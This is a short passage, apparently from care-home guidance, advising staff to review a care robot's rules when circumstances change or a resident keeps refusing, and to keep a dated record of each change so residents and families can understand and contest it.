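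Staff should also review the rules whenever the facts behind them change. A new roommate, a move to the ground floor, a stroke or a software update that gives the robot a better camera can each make an old rule wrong. Repeated refusals should prompt a review too, because the resident may be objecting to the rule itself. The home should keep a dated record of each change, who made it and why, so that a resident or her family can find out why the robot behaves differently and ask for the old rule back.
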